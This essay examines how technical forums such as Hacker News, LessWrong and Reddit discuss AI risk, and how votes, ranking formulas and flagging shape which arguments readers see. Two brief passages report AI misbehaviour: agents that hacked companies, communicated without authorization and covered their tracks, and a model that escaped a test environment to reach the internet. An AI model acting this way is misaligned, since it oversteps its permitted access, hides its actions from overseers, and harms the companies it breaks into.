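# Online technical forums as places to reason about AI risk

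## Which forums discuss AI risk, and what would it mean for them to do it well?

A technical forum is a public discussion site whose members are mostly programmers, researchers or people who follow technical subjects closely. Members post links or essays, other members vote and comment on them, and software ranks the posts. A handful of these sites host much of the public argument about AI risk, which is the possibility of serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents, loss of human control and extinction. The main sites are Hacker News, LessWrong and its offshoot the Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum, Lobsters, and three communities on Reddit.

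Some ideas from these forums seem to have spread as far as China. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, said on a podcast that the risks people in China wanted to discuss looked extremely similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He added that he couldn't tell how much of the similarity was causal.

### The forums

Hacker News covers the widest range of subjects. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young technology companies, owns and funds it, though Hacker News' *FAQ* describes the team that runs it as editorially independent. Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, was its only public moderator for years, until he introduced a second, who posts as tomhow, in *Tell HN* in April 2025. Most contributors are programmers or people who work at start-ups. Hacker News' *Guidelines* allow stories about anything that "gratifies one's intellectual curiosity", but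 rule out most stories about politics, crime and celebrities. A new AI model easily qualifies, but a bill to regulate one may not. In 2020 dang estimated the readership at about 5 million a month, with some 1,500 submissions and 10,000 comments a day, and described ten years of growth as basically a straight line.

LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about how to reason well, built around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site's history, activity in 2015 was a fraction of its earlier peak, after Yudkowsky and the site's other leading writer had moved on to other projects, and it recovered because of a relaunch in 2017. The team behind the relaunch is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley. AI has become the dominant subject, and the contributors include safety researchers, some at leading AI companies,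 as well as bloggers and hobbyists. The site had about 4.2 million unique users in 2025, but far fewer people write for it. In November of that year, members published 748 posts, 212 of them by participants in a single writing residency.

The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a narrower forum for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Lightcone built it because in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field without personally knowing one of a few researchers. Lightcone estimates that 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough by 2020.

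The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its topics include global health, animal welfare and AI risk. CEA counted 11,419 people who logged in during 2025, of whom 1,798 read at least twenty posts and also wrote something. Both figures barely changed from 2024, although engagement with CEA's programmes as a whole grew by 20–25%. Not everyone there thinks the forum should aim to grow. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing member of the forum's team described a trade-off between growth and "tending the garden", and doubted the health of the movement's work on figuring out what does the most good.

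The programmer Peter Bhat Harkins maintains Lobsters, a small site about computing. New users need an invitation from a member, and anyone can look up who invited whom. *Lobste.rs*, a blogger's comparison of the site with Hacker News, reported that it had about 20,000 accounts in April 2026. Members tend to discuss AI risk when it relates to programming.

Reddit, a much larger site, is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Researchers and engineers discuss papers on r/MachineLearning, which has more machine learning researchers than any other subreddit. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* lists roughly 3.1 million members, and AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning* describes tags that separate research from projects, news and open discussion. Many arguments about extinction depend on claims about AGI (artificial general intelligence,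 meaning AI that matches people across most mental work), but the subreddit's own description directs anyone who wants to discuss AGI to r/singularity.

r/singularity, where it sends people, is bigger and much looser. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* lists about 4.0 million members, most of whom joined in 2023 and 2024. The forum's subject is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and radically changes civilization. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study that drew on posts from eleven subreddits, describes it as a place for speculative questions about technological and existential change. People also post jokes there. In the Hive Index's tally of labelled posts for one month of late 2026, 20 were memes or "shitposting" and 11 were "discussion".

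Members of r/LocalLLaMA run AI models on their own machines. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found casual users, enthusiasts and industry practitioners there, and counted 61,408 different commenters between March 2023 and January 2025. By April 2025 the forum was among the largest 1% of subreddits. But in the busy threads the researchers sampled, the median commenter wrote only one comment.

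These sizes can't be compared directly, because they variously count readers, logins and subscriptions, and a Reddit member may not have visited in years. A safer conclusion is that AI risk is a side topic in most of the big communities. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) gathered 77,729 posts from r/singularity and 70,812 from r/LocalLLaMA, but only 3,434 from r/ControlProblem, the subreddit about keeping advanced AI under control.

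### The life of a post

When a member of Hacker News submits a link to an AI company's new safety report, the link appears on a page of the newest submissions with one point. Readers who like it can add points, but nobody can vote it down. In *Is Show HN Dead?*, Cnops (2026) found that 37% of posts sharing people's own projects stay at one point, as do 26% of other stories.

If the early votes come quickly enough, the link reaches the front page, the ranked list that most visitors see first. Rank depends on points and age, but also on anti-abuse software, a program that demotes overheated discussions, and the moderators. Readers then comment on the link and vote on each other's comments. A member's karma is the running total of votes on their posts and comments. On Hacker News, enough karma unlocks powers such as downvoting comments, and a comment with enough downvotes fades to grey. On LessWrong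 and the EA Forum, votes from members with more karma also count for more.

A reader with about 30 karma can also flag the story as not belonging. Flags push a story down the ranking, and as dang has explained, enough of them will kill it, which closes the discussion and hides the story from everyone who hasn't chosen to see dead posts. Y Combinator's *Two HN Announcements* introduced the "vouch", which revives a dead post when enough members use it. Lobsters makes its members pick a reason for each flag, such as "spam" or "unkind".

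Downvotes alone don't kill a comment on Hacker News, although they briefly did. Altman (2014) reported in *An Update on Hacker News* that users found this too harsh a punishment for unpopular opinions, and that the team reversed it.

Moderators can overrule much of this. They can remove a post, cancel unfair flags, change a story's rank, or detach a comment from a thread it has derailed. They can also ban members or impose rate limits, which cap how often a member may post or comment. After two weeks, a thread closes to new comments. Search engines still find it, but anyone who later spots a mistake has to correct it somewhere else. LessWrong leaves its threads open, so someone can post a correction years later, though few people are likely to see it.

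### Why AI risk is hard for a crowd to judge

Forums are well suited to discussing some kinds of AI risk. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of two Reddit communities, cites earlier research in which online discussion revealed harms that technical audits struggle to detect, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot and a feeling of being manipulated. People who suffer these harms can describe them on a forum, and others can say whether the same thing happened to them.

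Loss of control and extinction are harder for crowds to forecast, because crowds do best when they soon learn whether they were right, as people who bet on horses do. If optimists about extinction are wrong, they find out too late for it to help, and pessimists can always say that the catastrophe is still coming.

A forum can't simply defer to the experts either, because they disagree widely. *Why They Disagree* (2025) mapped the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and attributed most of their disagreement to different beliefs about cause and effect and about what will happen next, and less of it to moral differences. The paper also describes an earlier project in which opposing experts held months of structured debate and converged little. A comment thread that lasts an afternoon is unlikely to do better, so agreement among members is a poor measure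 of a forum. But if the experts disagree mostly about predictions, at least some of their claims can be checked.

Many participants also have a stake in the answer. Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, which invests in technology companies, and Altman, who was its president when he wrote about flagging in 2014, now runs OpenAI. The site's stated policy is to moderate less when a story concerns Y Combinator or its companies. Lee and colleagues found that people on r/LocalLLaMA valued privacy, local control and freedom from companies' content restrictions. Some people see limits on releasing model files as a safety measure, because a developer can't recall a model once its files are public, and those limits would directly affect this community. A safety researcher on LessWrong has the opposite stake, since their career makes more sense if the danger is real. Votes on these forums therefore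 aren't a neutral sample, though having a stake doesn't make anyone's argument wrong, and industry people often know things that outsiders don't.

The safety report a company publishes with a new model can run past a hundred pages, and the detail that matters may be a condition attached to one test. A front-page discussion is often mostly over before anyone could have finished reading the report.

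### Four tests of a forum's health

Four questions are a better guide to whether a forum improves its members' judgement than its manners or traffic, though both of those are easy to see. Good manners probably help, since people explain themselves more patiently to someone who isn't sneering. But the members of a polite or large forum can still agree on something false.

Comments that depend on something only a reader of the source would know are a good sign that people have taken in the material, while comments that just quote the headline are a bad sign.

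In a forum that discusses AI risk well, members find and correct errors, and the corrections reach the people who saw the mistakes. Even a perfect rebuttal does little good at the bottom of a page if those people never see it.

One test of a forum is whether informed dissenters stay, meaning people who know the subject and think the local majority is wrong. Every forum loses members, and some departures do no harm, but it is worrying when knowledgeable critics leave faster than knowledgeable supporters.

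A forum that discusses AI risk well should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things its members rate 70% likely should happen. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, but people on forums also predict what next year's models will do, which accidents will happen and which laws governments will pass. A good record on those questions is only weak evidence that a group's extinction forecasts are reliable, but it is more informative than no record.

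A discussion can be friendly and still be unhealthy, as an invented thread shows. An AI company publishes a 180-page report on its new model. Someone submits a blogger's summary under the title "New model gives no real help with bioweapons, tests find". Within ten minutes, a well-liked member writes that this is reassuring, that the scare was always overdone, and that he'd be amazed if it changed in the next five years. The comment gets 400 points. The replies are friendly and some are funny, but they mention only what is in the title.

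Five hours later a biologist who has worked on this kind of test points to page 94. The company ran the test with the model's safety filters on, and the model helped a great deal when they were off. Her comment gets three points and one reply, from someone who thanks her warmly and says the general picture still seems right. Everyone is polite, and the moderators have no reason to step in. The blogger never fixes the summary. The biologist has had this happen twice before, and she doesn't post again.

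Fourteen months later the company announces that its next model gives dangerous help even with the filters on. The old thread is closed, and no one goes back to check the prediction. The well-liked member writes the top comment on the new story, as sure of himself as before. The thread would have failed in the same way on a forum of pessimists, with a summary that exaggerated the danger and a biologist who pointed out that the filters had held.

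## How do votes decide which arguments about AI get seen?

In the invented thread about the 180-page report, the reassuring comment got 400 points and the biologist's correction got three. Her comment got so few because she posted it after most of the voters had left, not because anyone hid it. It is hard for a late comment to catch up on a forum that ranks by votes, because early votes move a post to where more people can see it and vote for it.

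### The ranking formula

The most detailed public account of how Hacker News orders its stories is more than a decade old. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days. He found that their order mostly matched a formula in a released version of the site's code:

score = (points − 1)^0.8 / (hours + 2)^1.8 × penalty

A new story starts with one point, but its ranking score is zero until someone else votes for it. The score is multiplied by a penalty factor, which is 1 for most stories and lower for the rest. Age has a larger exponent than votes in the formula, so every story eventually sinks. A day-old story would need about 3,900 points to rank as high as one that got 31 points in its first hour.

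Suppose a company's announcement of a new model has 101 points after four hours, and an essay arguing that such models could cause human extinction has 31 points after one hour. The announcement scores 100^0.8 / 6^1.8, or about 1.58. The essay scores 30^0.8 / 3^1.8, or about 2.10, so it ranks higher with less than a third of the points. A penalty of 0.5 would cut the essay's score to 1.05, placing the essay below the announcement.

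An argument in the comments could be enough to trigger that penalty. Shirriff found that a story lost rank once it had at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. He saw an article about Chromebook laptops drop from 5th place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments. In the released code the penalty is (votes / comments)², though he suspected that the live site used a cube. If the essay had 44 comments, its penalty would be about 0.50 with the square and 0.35 with the cube. The rule is meant to stop flame wars and probably does stop some. But an essay about extinction can easily draw more comments than votes because people disagree with it, and the formula penalizes it even if the disagreement is civil.

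Other penalties were common too, affecting on average about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of those on the second page. Stories from some popular sites, including the Guardian, Medium and YouTube, seemed to be penalised automatically, as did anything with "NSA" (the US National Security Agency) in the title. Shirriff couldn't tell whether moderators or members' flags caused the rest. His own article fell off the front page minutes after reaching it, and he later heard that software for detecting organised voting had been triggered by mistake.

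It's hard to say how much of this still holds. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gave the same formula for 2014 data but thought that penalties made little difference in most cases. The NSA penalty is gone. In the 2014 thread *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, submitted by edwintorok, someone who appears to be a moderator said the penalty was meant to keep copycat and follow-up stories from clogging the front page, and that the site turns such special cases off once a big wave of news subsides.

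Hacker News' current FAQ still describes dividing points by a power of a story's age, and lists "account or site weighting" among the other factors, without giving numbers. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009), an earlier post on Shirriff's blog, notes that the site's staff can change the constants or the whole algorithm while the server is running. The worked example therefore shows how this kind of ranking behaves, but today's settings may well differ.

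According to the FAQ, the software ranks comments in the same basic way. If the 2013 numbers applied to comments, the biologist would need roughly 35 points in her first half hour to rank as high as the 400-point comment. Fewer people would probably be voting by then, since Shirriff found that voting on a story slows after the first hour or two.

### What one early vote does

Early votes can also change how later readers vote. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on this, run on a social news site where members vote on each other's comments. Over five months, the researchers took 101,281 new comments, gave a random few one false upvote and others one false downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the false votes were assigned at random, the comments themselves couldn't account for a difference in later voting.

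On that site, the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. This is social influence bias, the change in a person's rating caused by seeing how others have rated. False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They led to some extra downvotes, but extra upvotes roughly cancelled these out, apparently because other readers wanted to correct a score they thought unfair.

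It isn't clear how far this applies to arguments about AI. The researchers found snowballing in discussions of politics, business and culture but couldn't detect it in discussions of information technology, and AI risk belongs to both groups. The correction of unfair downvotes may also be specific to that site. *Characterizing behavioral trends in a community driven discussion platform* (Thukral, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment in which random upvotes raised the final scores of posts but not comments, and random downvotes lowered both. Hacker News shows a comment's score only to its author, which should weaken the effect, though everyone can see which comment is at the top.

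Luck matters for stories as well. Stoddard looked at Hacker News stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. They had done equally well so far, and the page they landed on depended on what else people had posted that day. Those that landed on the front page ended with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for the third. Few visitors go past the front page, so most stories that started on later pages had little chance of being seen.

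### Do the best posts still win?

Despite all this, Stoddard found that popularity tracked quality better than he'd expected. He had thought the final scores would be closer to noise.

His result depends on his definition of quality: the score an article would get if every article were shown to the same number of people, without scores or other signals of popularity. Nobody can observe that directly, so he estimated it by recording votes every ten minutes for about two weeks. He then fitted a model that split the rate of new votes into a part due to the article itself and parts due to its position on the page, its age and its current score.

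Stoddard checked the method on data from MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. Most participants saw the songs ranked by earlier downloads, while a comparison group saw them in random order with no download counts. His model used only the data from participants who could see the counts, and it predicted the relative popularity of songs in the comparison group very well.

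On Hacker News, the rank correlation between articles' estimated quality and their actual scores was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical. On five large subreddits, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Mediocre articles rarely became very popular, and good ones rarely did badly once they had a reasonable number of readers. An unlucky start can ruin one story's chances without changing the overall ranking much.

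Stoddard had to leave out stories that attracted too few votes, so his result doesn't show how many good essays went unnoticed. Members submitted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News in that period, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Some posts succeed when people repost them. Stoddard cites a study by Gilbert of popular images on Reddit, which found that people had posted over half of them before, to no response. A detailed criticism of a safety report may not get a second chance, because by the time someone reposts it, readers have turned to other news. The subreddits Stoddard studied were also general ones, such as r/pics and r/worldnews, not technical forums.

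Stoddard's definition of quality is a more serious limitation for AI risk, because it measures how much voters would like something if they gave it a fair look. Some voters won't have read the article, and if most members of a forum would upvote a reassuring but mistaken summary of it, the summary counts as high quality and a fair ranking would put it at the top.

Oktar and Lombrozo (2024), in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, explain why a vote total is weak evidence about a factual question. Unlike an argument, a total gives you no reasons to check. It only shows that other people approved, so how much you should learn from it depends on how reliable those people are on that subject. Hacker News voters are probably good judges of whether a programming benchmark is fair and probably worse judges of a bioweapons test, but a score of 400 points doesn't show that difference.

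### How much of the front page is about AI?

Three counts show how fast AI stories have multiplied on Hacker News, and each of them defines an AI story differently.

The longest count of AI stories on Hacker News covers 24,910 stories that reached the top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. Zach Perkel, who works at the AI company Fractal, compiled it and, according to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, used the language model GPT-5-mini for the analysis. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports 39 AI stories in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 174 in the quarter after that. The third quarter of 2025 had 337 when it was only half over. That last number looks high, since the sample averages about ten stories a day and 337 in 46 days would be roughly 70% of the total. The model may have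 classified too many stories as being about AI.

beekthos (2026), in *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, used a much simpler method, which was to search the titles of all new submissions for "AI" as a separate word. The share was 0.8% in January 2022, 10.9% across 2025 and 14.4% for 2026 up to the time of the count. A longer list of words, including "LLM", "GPT" and the names of models and companies, raised the 2026 figure to 21.9%. Anyone can check a count like this, but it misses stories whose titles don't use the words.

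It also measures what members submit, before most of the voting. *How much of HN is AI?* (lcamtuf, 2026) looked at what voters promote, using the top five stories for each day of February 2026, and found only three days without news about language models. If the top five were a random draw from submissions, 22% of which were about AI, about eight days that month would have had no AI stories. So votes probably lift AI stories, though part of the difference could come from a human reader spotting stories that a word search would miss.

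None of these counts separates AI risk from other AI topics, and lcamtuf noticed that many of the stories were vendor announcements. The front page holds only 30 stories, so an essay about losing control of AI has to compete with a steady supply of product launches, many of which appeal to the same readers.

Critical stories seem to do well in that competition. In Perkel's data, the share of top AI stories that were negative rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach (2026) looked at 32,000 posts on all subjects and found that the negative ones averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for posts overall. The overall average includes the negative posts, so the other 35% must have averaged about 14.

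Dubach tried six classifiers and all of them leaned negative, but that doesn't show that they would all produce the same gap in points. He also found that a small fraction of posts gets most of the attention, so a few popular posts can move an average a long way. He says he can't tell whether a negative tone wins votes or whether controversial subjects attract both criticism and votes, but he guesses that it's some of each.

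Even if negativity does win votes, it's unclear which side of the argument about AI risk would benefit, because an essay warning of extinction could count as negative, and so could one that calls such warnings marketing. Most of the negativity Dubach saw was substantive criticism of technology and the industry, which a forum needs. Posts that calmly report an ambiguous test result are the most likely to be overlooked.

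### Weighted votes and a second axis

According to Hacker News, posts by members with more karma don't rank higher. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, members can cast normal or strong votes, and the weight of a strong vote grows roughly with the logarithm of the member's karma. Going from 100 karma to 1,000 therefore adds about as much weight to a strong vote as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

The case for weighting votes is that members with a long record of useful contributions are better judges than new members, and that weighting protects a small forum from a sudden influx of newcomers. The logarithm stops a few veterans from outvoting everyone else. But karma itself comes from votes, so members who say what the majority likes gain more power over what the majority reads next. If a forum's regulars were wrong about AI risk, weighting would make the mistake harder to correct. Weighting would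 help only if karma tracked good judgement, and a member's karma doesn't go down when their predictions turn out to be wrong.

When a forum has only one kind of vote, an upvote can mean "more people should read this" or "I agree", so a careful argument may rank low because readers dislike its conclusion. In 2022 LessWrong introduced two-axis voting, which separates the two meanings, on every new comment thread, and the EA Forum followed about two months later. Agreement votes change neither the author's karma nor the order of comments, so a comment with a negative agreement score can stay near the top if readers vote it worth reading.

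When the EA Forum adopted a separate vote for agreement, one member objected that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something and wanting more people to see it. Other members replied that this comment was a good example, since they had upvoted it and disagreed with it. The objector was amused but still expected their own two votes to match in the vast majority of cases. If most members vote like that, the agreement vote will add little information.

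The evidence that separate agreement voting works is weak. Many members said they liked it, and one pointed to comments that had changed their mind despite their disagreement. Another observed that karma and agreement still tend to be correlated. The EA Forum's team had planned a fuller test in which authors would opt in, but it went slowly. The team then switched the feature on everywhere because it liked the results so far. A better test would turn on the second vote in randomly chosen threads and compare how dissenting comments fare with and without it.

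Two-axis voting wouldn't have helped the biologist, because nobody downvoted her. It also doesn't change whose approval counts. Bridging-based ranking would, because it rewards comments that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

### One discussion in 66 different orders

A forum can also change what readers see by sorting comments differently, even if the votes stay the same. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, took 1.2 million comments from the website of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper, and sorted each discussion in 66 ways. They combined eleven basic orders, such as oldest first or most upvotes first, with three ways of showing replies, and tried each combination with and without the editors' favourite comments pinned to the top.

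They then measured how varied the vocabulary was in the first ten comments, how difficult the text was, how closely it matched the article and how positive it sounded. For each feature, they added up the comments' scores from the top down and compared the running total with what a random order would give. On the resulting scale, 1 is the best possible order for that feature, 0 is no better than random and −1 is the worst possible.

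Sorting comments by oldest first brought up ones that were closer to the article, more positive and plainer in vocabulary, while sorting by newest first brought up ones that had drifted away from the article. Sorting by the number of upvotes a statistical model predicted had one of the strongest effects. Compared with a random order, it raised the scores for varied vocabulary by 0.42 and closeness to the article by 0.30, and lowered the score for positive tone by 0.12. Hiding replies raised closeness to the article by 0.18, since replies tend to be about each other.

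Editors and readers also favour different comments. When Böwing and Gildersleve compared the editors' picks at *Der Standard* with the same number of most-upvoted comments, they found an average similarity of 59.5%. An earlier study of the *New York Times* had found an overlap of only 17.2%. The editors at *Der Standard* leaned towards longer and more complex comments, while readers preferred shorter, simpler ones. Readers also favoured authors who already had many followers more than the editors did. That preference would help the well-liked member in the invented thread.

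The researchers only re-sorted existing comments. On a live forum, a new order would also change who replies and how they vote. They also didn't measure whether the comments were true, and a comment with difficult words can still be false. But most users never change the default order, so whoever sets it has a lot of influence over how the discussion appears. On a thread about a long safety report, sorting by oldest first would favour people who commented before anyone could have read it. Sorting by newest first would have put the biologist at the top, but only until the next few people commented.

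## What does flagging do to discussion of AI?

Hacker News has no downvote for stories, so an ordinary member can push one down only by flagging it. Someone who is merely tired of a subject can hide a story instead, but only from their own view.

### How a flag works

A single popular comment can earn a member enough karma to flag. Only the staff know how many flags it takes to kill a story. In early 2025, a member who posted *Ask HN* was refreshing a thread every few minutes and saw it go from normal to flagged and dead in about 30 seconds, after the thread had been up for almost an hour. Another member guessed that a fairly small number of flags is enough. Nobody outside the staff can see the count, so the flags may have been building up the whole time.

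Vouching, which revives dead posts, has the same karma threshold as flagging. Y Combinator added it because banned accounts sometimes write good comments, spam filters make mistakes, and people sometimes flag unfairly. The moderators promised to review every vouched-for post and to take vouching away from anyone who abuses it.

Members can only vouch for dead posts, so vouching does nothing for a story that flags have pushed to the third page without killing it. Restoring a dead post also takes time, because it depends on the few readers who have chosen to see dead posts. Under the 2013 ranking formula, a story restored six hours after submission needs about nine times as many points as a one-hour-old story to rank equally high.

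Moderators can respond more directly by turning the flags off. In *Stories removed from the Hacker News Front Page, updated in real time* (2026), a thread started by akyuu, the moderator tomhow wrote that the team restores the visibility and rank of unfairly flagged posts. Members who keep flagging because of political disagreement lose the ability to flag.

Outsiders see little of the flagging process. Heavily flagged posts carry a label, and a page called "active" ranks stories without counting flags. But the site doesn't publish who flagged a story, how many people did, or whether a moderator stepped in. dang calls votes and flags "intimate data" and thinks most members would feel betrayed if he disclosed them. One member suggested publishing only totals, such as how many flags a story received or how many came from high-karma accounts. He replied that this would just give people more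 material to fit to their existing beliefs, but said he could be wrong.

Flagged posts are also missing from the public data feed that outside programs use. The programmer Simon Willison quotes dang's explanation that many other sites were displaying them as ordinary posts.

Reddit gives its ordinary members less power than Hacker News does. A report on Reddit sends a post to the subreddit's volunteer moderators, who decide whether to remove it. The report doesn't lower the post's rank, although moderators can set a program to remove posts automatically after a certain number of reports. MetaFilter, an older discussion site, works in a similar way. According to its *3 FAQ tagged with flags*, flags go into a queue and moderators look at every flagged item. Under a system like that, members who dislike a subject can't bury it by reporting unless a moderator agrees with them. However, spam and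 abuse stay up until a moderator removes them, and a few volunteers hold a power that Hacker News spreads across a large membership.

### The rule for long-running stories

Hacker News moderators leave many flags in place because they agree with them. When a big story runs for weeks, they want a major thread each time significant new information comes out, and they let the copies and follow-ups sink. dang traces this practice to 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance. Repetitive stories filled the front page, members complained, and the moderators worked out afterwards how they should have handled it. The penalty that Shirriff found on titles containing "NSA" dates from the same year. Hacker News also buries reposts as duplicates if the story has had significant attention in the past year or so.

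The rule is meant to keep conversation fresh. If ten articles about one event reach the front page, people will mostly say the same things under each, and nine other subjects will lose their place.

Repeated incidents can be evidence about AI risk, though. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to cover their tracks. Anyone judging the risk needs to know how often such incidents happen, but a fifth one gives people little new to discuss, so it looks like a follow-up.

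Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's models are dangerously hard to control. Ten independent reports then come out, each justifying raising the odds by a fifth. By the end the reader should think the chance is about 25%, though no single report would have raised it by as much as four percentage points. A moderator could reasonably decide that none of the ten contained significant new information. Reassuring evidence can also accumulate this way, and the rule would hide that too.

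Product launches pass the test much more easily, because even a slightly improved version has a name, a release date and a page to link to. Plushcap's *Anthropic on HN* (2026) lists the points for posts from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between February and July 2026, and the announcements got 2,326, 1,952, 1,748 and 1,778 points.

The rule leaves some room for evidence that accumulates slowly. A review that gathered a year of incidents could count as new even if none of them did on its own, and dang has asked members to tell him when flags hit a story with new information. The rule also doesn't keep arguments about AI and government off the site. The two highest-scoring posts on Plushcap's list were Anthropic's statements about a US government directive to suspend access to one of its models (3,148 points) and about its discussions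 with the Department of War (2,918).

### Can a minority bury a subject?

The biggest recent fight over flagging was about Elon Musk. In early 2025 he was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut US federal agencies, and some members of Hacker News complained that a minority was flagging every story about it. They thought the subject was clearly relevant to the site because a technology executive was changing the government partly by technical means.

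dang replied that DOGE was the most discussed topic on Hacker News and that members were also flagging most of the submissions about it. So many people were submitting stories that some got through even though most didn't. One thread, about the young engineers working for DOGE, had 2,954 comments and was the largest in three months.

Those numbers refute the claim that Hacker News had shut the subject out, but they don't show that the best stories got through. A large thread about one article is little help to someone whose article contained a different and more important fact, and most readers never saw the stories that flags had killed.

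dang has also defended flagging as a system. In about December 2025, he argued that the site couldn't work by upvotes alone, because the front page would fill with the most sensational and indignant topics. He wants members to flag most political stories, including ones that matter more than anything on the front page. He compared Hacker News to a toy store: food is more important than toys, but that doesn't oblige a toy store to give food more shelf space. Moderators turn the flags off when a political story has significant new information, some appeal to curiosity and a chance of a substantive discussion, provided there haven't been too many political stories lately.

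He says the members who flag political stories either don't want politics on the site or dislike the politics of a particular story. Almost all have established accounts, so he doubts that they are fake or paid. In January 2026 he checked every account that had flagged one disputed story. About half a dozen seemed to flag for purely political reasons, which he called a small fraction of the total.

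He then posted 56 other stories that the remaining accounts had flagged. They included an introduction to database indexes, an article about cats and schizophrenia, and a report of a massacre in Iran. About eight concerned AI, mostly coding tools and other products, and none was about AI risk. The list makes it hard to believe these members were all pursuing one political cause. But dang picked the examples, so they can't show how often people flag any particular subject.

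Half a dozen flaggers could still matter if a few flags are enough to sink a story, but only the staff know whether they are. Motive may matter less than either side supposes, because a hundred members who are tired of AI could bury an important safety result as thoroughly as a hundred who wanted to suppress it.

Some members make the charge about AI specifically. In the thread akyuu started, one complained that a new release of Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, gets an excited discussion, while well-researched articles about Grok's political slant get flagged. The member gave no counts, but if that were the general pattern, it would seriously distort a forum's judgement of AI, because the forum would be treating launches as technology and harms as politics.

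dang thinks that impressions like this are unreliable. In a 2026 exchange about hostility to AI, he argued that people notice the posts they dislike more often than the ones they agree with, and feel them more strongly. Someone who likes AI therefore concludes that Hacker News is against it, and someone who dislikes AI concludes the opposite. He believes the effect is stronger there than on other sites because everyone shares the same threads. On Reddit, people with opposing views can keep to separate subreddits.

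johnfn, the member dang was answering, wasn't fully persuaded. He said nobody had insulted his ability as an engineer when he was a zealot for the programming language TypeScript, but people did insult those who used AI. dang replied that more people feel intensely about AI than about TypeScript, which could explain the difference.

dang's argument is a good reason not to trust anyone's sense of which side the flags favour, including a moderator's. But people on both sides would complain whether or not the flagging was fair, so their complaints can't settle the question. Someone has to count.

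### What outsiders can count

The GitHub user vitoplantamura publishes a running list of stories that have disappeared from the front page. The members who discussed it in akyuu's thread drew different conclusions from it. One, who said he read the site too much, recognised most of the removals as duplicates of recent stories. Another thought most were about politics or language models. A third looked in the January list for a story he knew had been flagged but couldn't find it, and wondered whether it had left the front page before the flags killed it.

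The list can show that a particular story vanished and when, but not whether the cause was flags, a duplicate, the software that demotes heated discussions, or a moderator. It also omits any story that members flagged before it reached the front page.

A large number of AI stories on the list wouldn't prove much either, because AI stories are so common on the site that they should account for many of the removals even if members flag them no more often than other stories. It would be more useful to know what proportion of AI stories are removed, and whether that proportion is higher for stories about risk than for stories about product launches.

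Some of the flagging may come from people who are tired of AI in general. One member in the thread said he liked significant news about language models but was sick of the same opinions from supporters and critics. If most flaggers feel that way, they will push down repetitive praise along with repetitive warnings. That would tilt the discussion less than one-sided flagging, but it would still hide evidence that builds up gradually.

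### Three stories from autumn 2026

Three events in autumn 2026 make a natural test, since each was important news about AI risk and none was a product launch.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. His post on X had more than 115 million views by the next day, when Axios published *Scoop* (2026).

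On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

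Of the three events, only the pause has been found linked to a Hacker News post. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), part of a daily digest of AI news, labels an article from The Verge as coming from Hacker News but gives no points, comments or flags. No such figures have been found for the resignation or the dismissals either. Their absence doesn't show that members flagged those stories or that nobody submitted them, so the three events don't yet count for or against the charge.

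A low score could easily be mistaken for suppression, as an earlier resignation shows. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, T-A's submission *Mrinank on X* had 2 points and 2 comments after two hours. Many ordinary stories do no better. The post may have gone unnoticed, or a different link to the same news may have done better.

Even complete figures for the three autumn events couldn't show whether members flag AI risk stories off the front page more often than launches. If members flagged off 20% of risk stories but only 10% of launches, there would be a 51% chance that all three stories stayed there, compared with 73% if members treated risk stories like launches. It would take about 200 stories of each kind to distinguish those two rates reliably.

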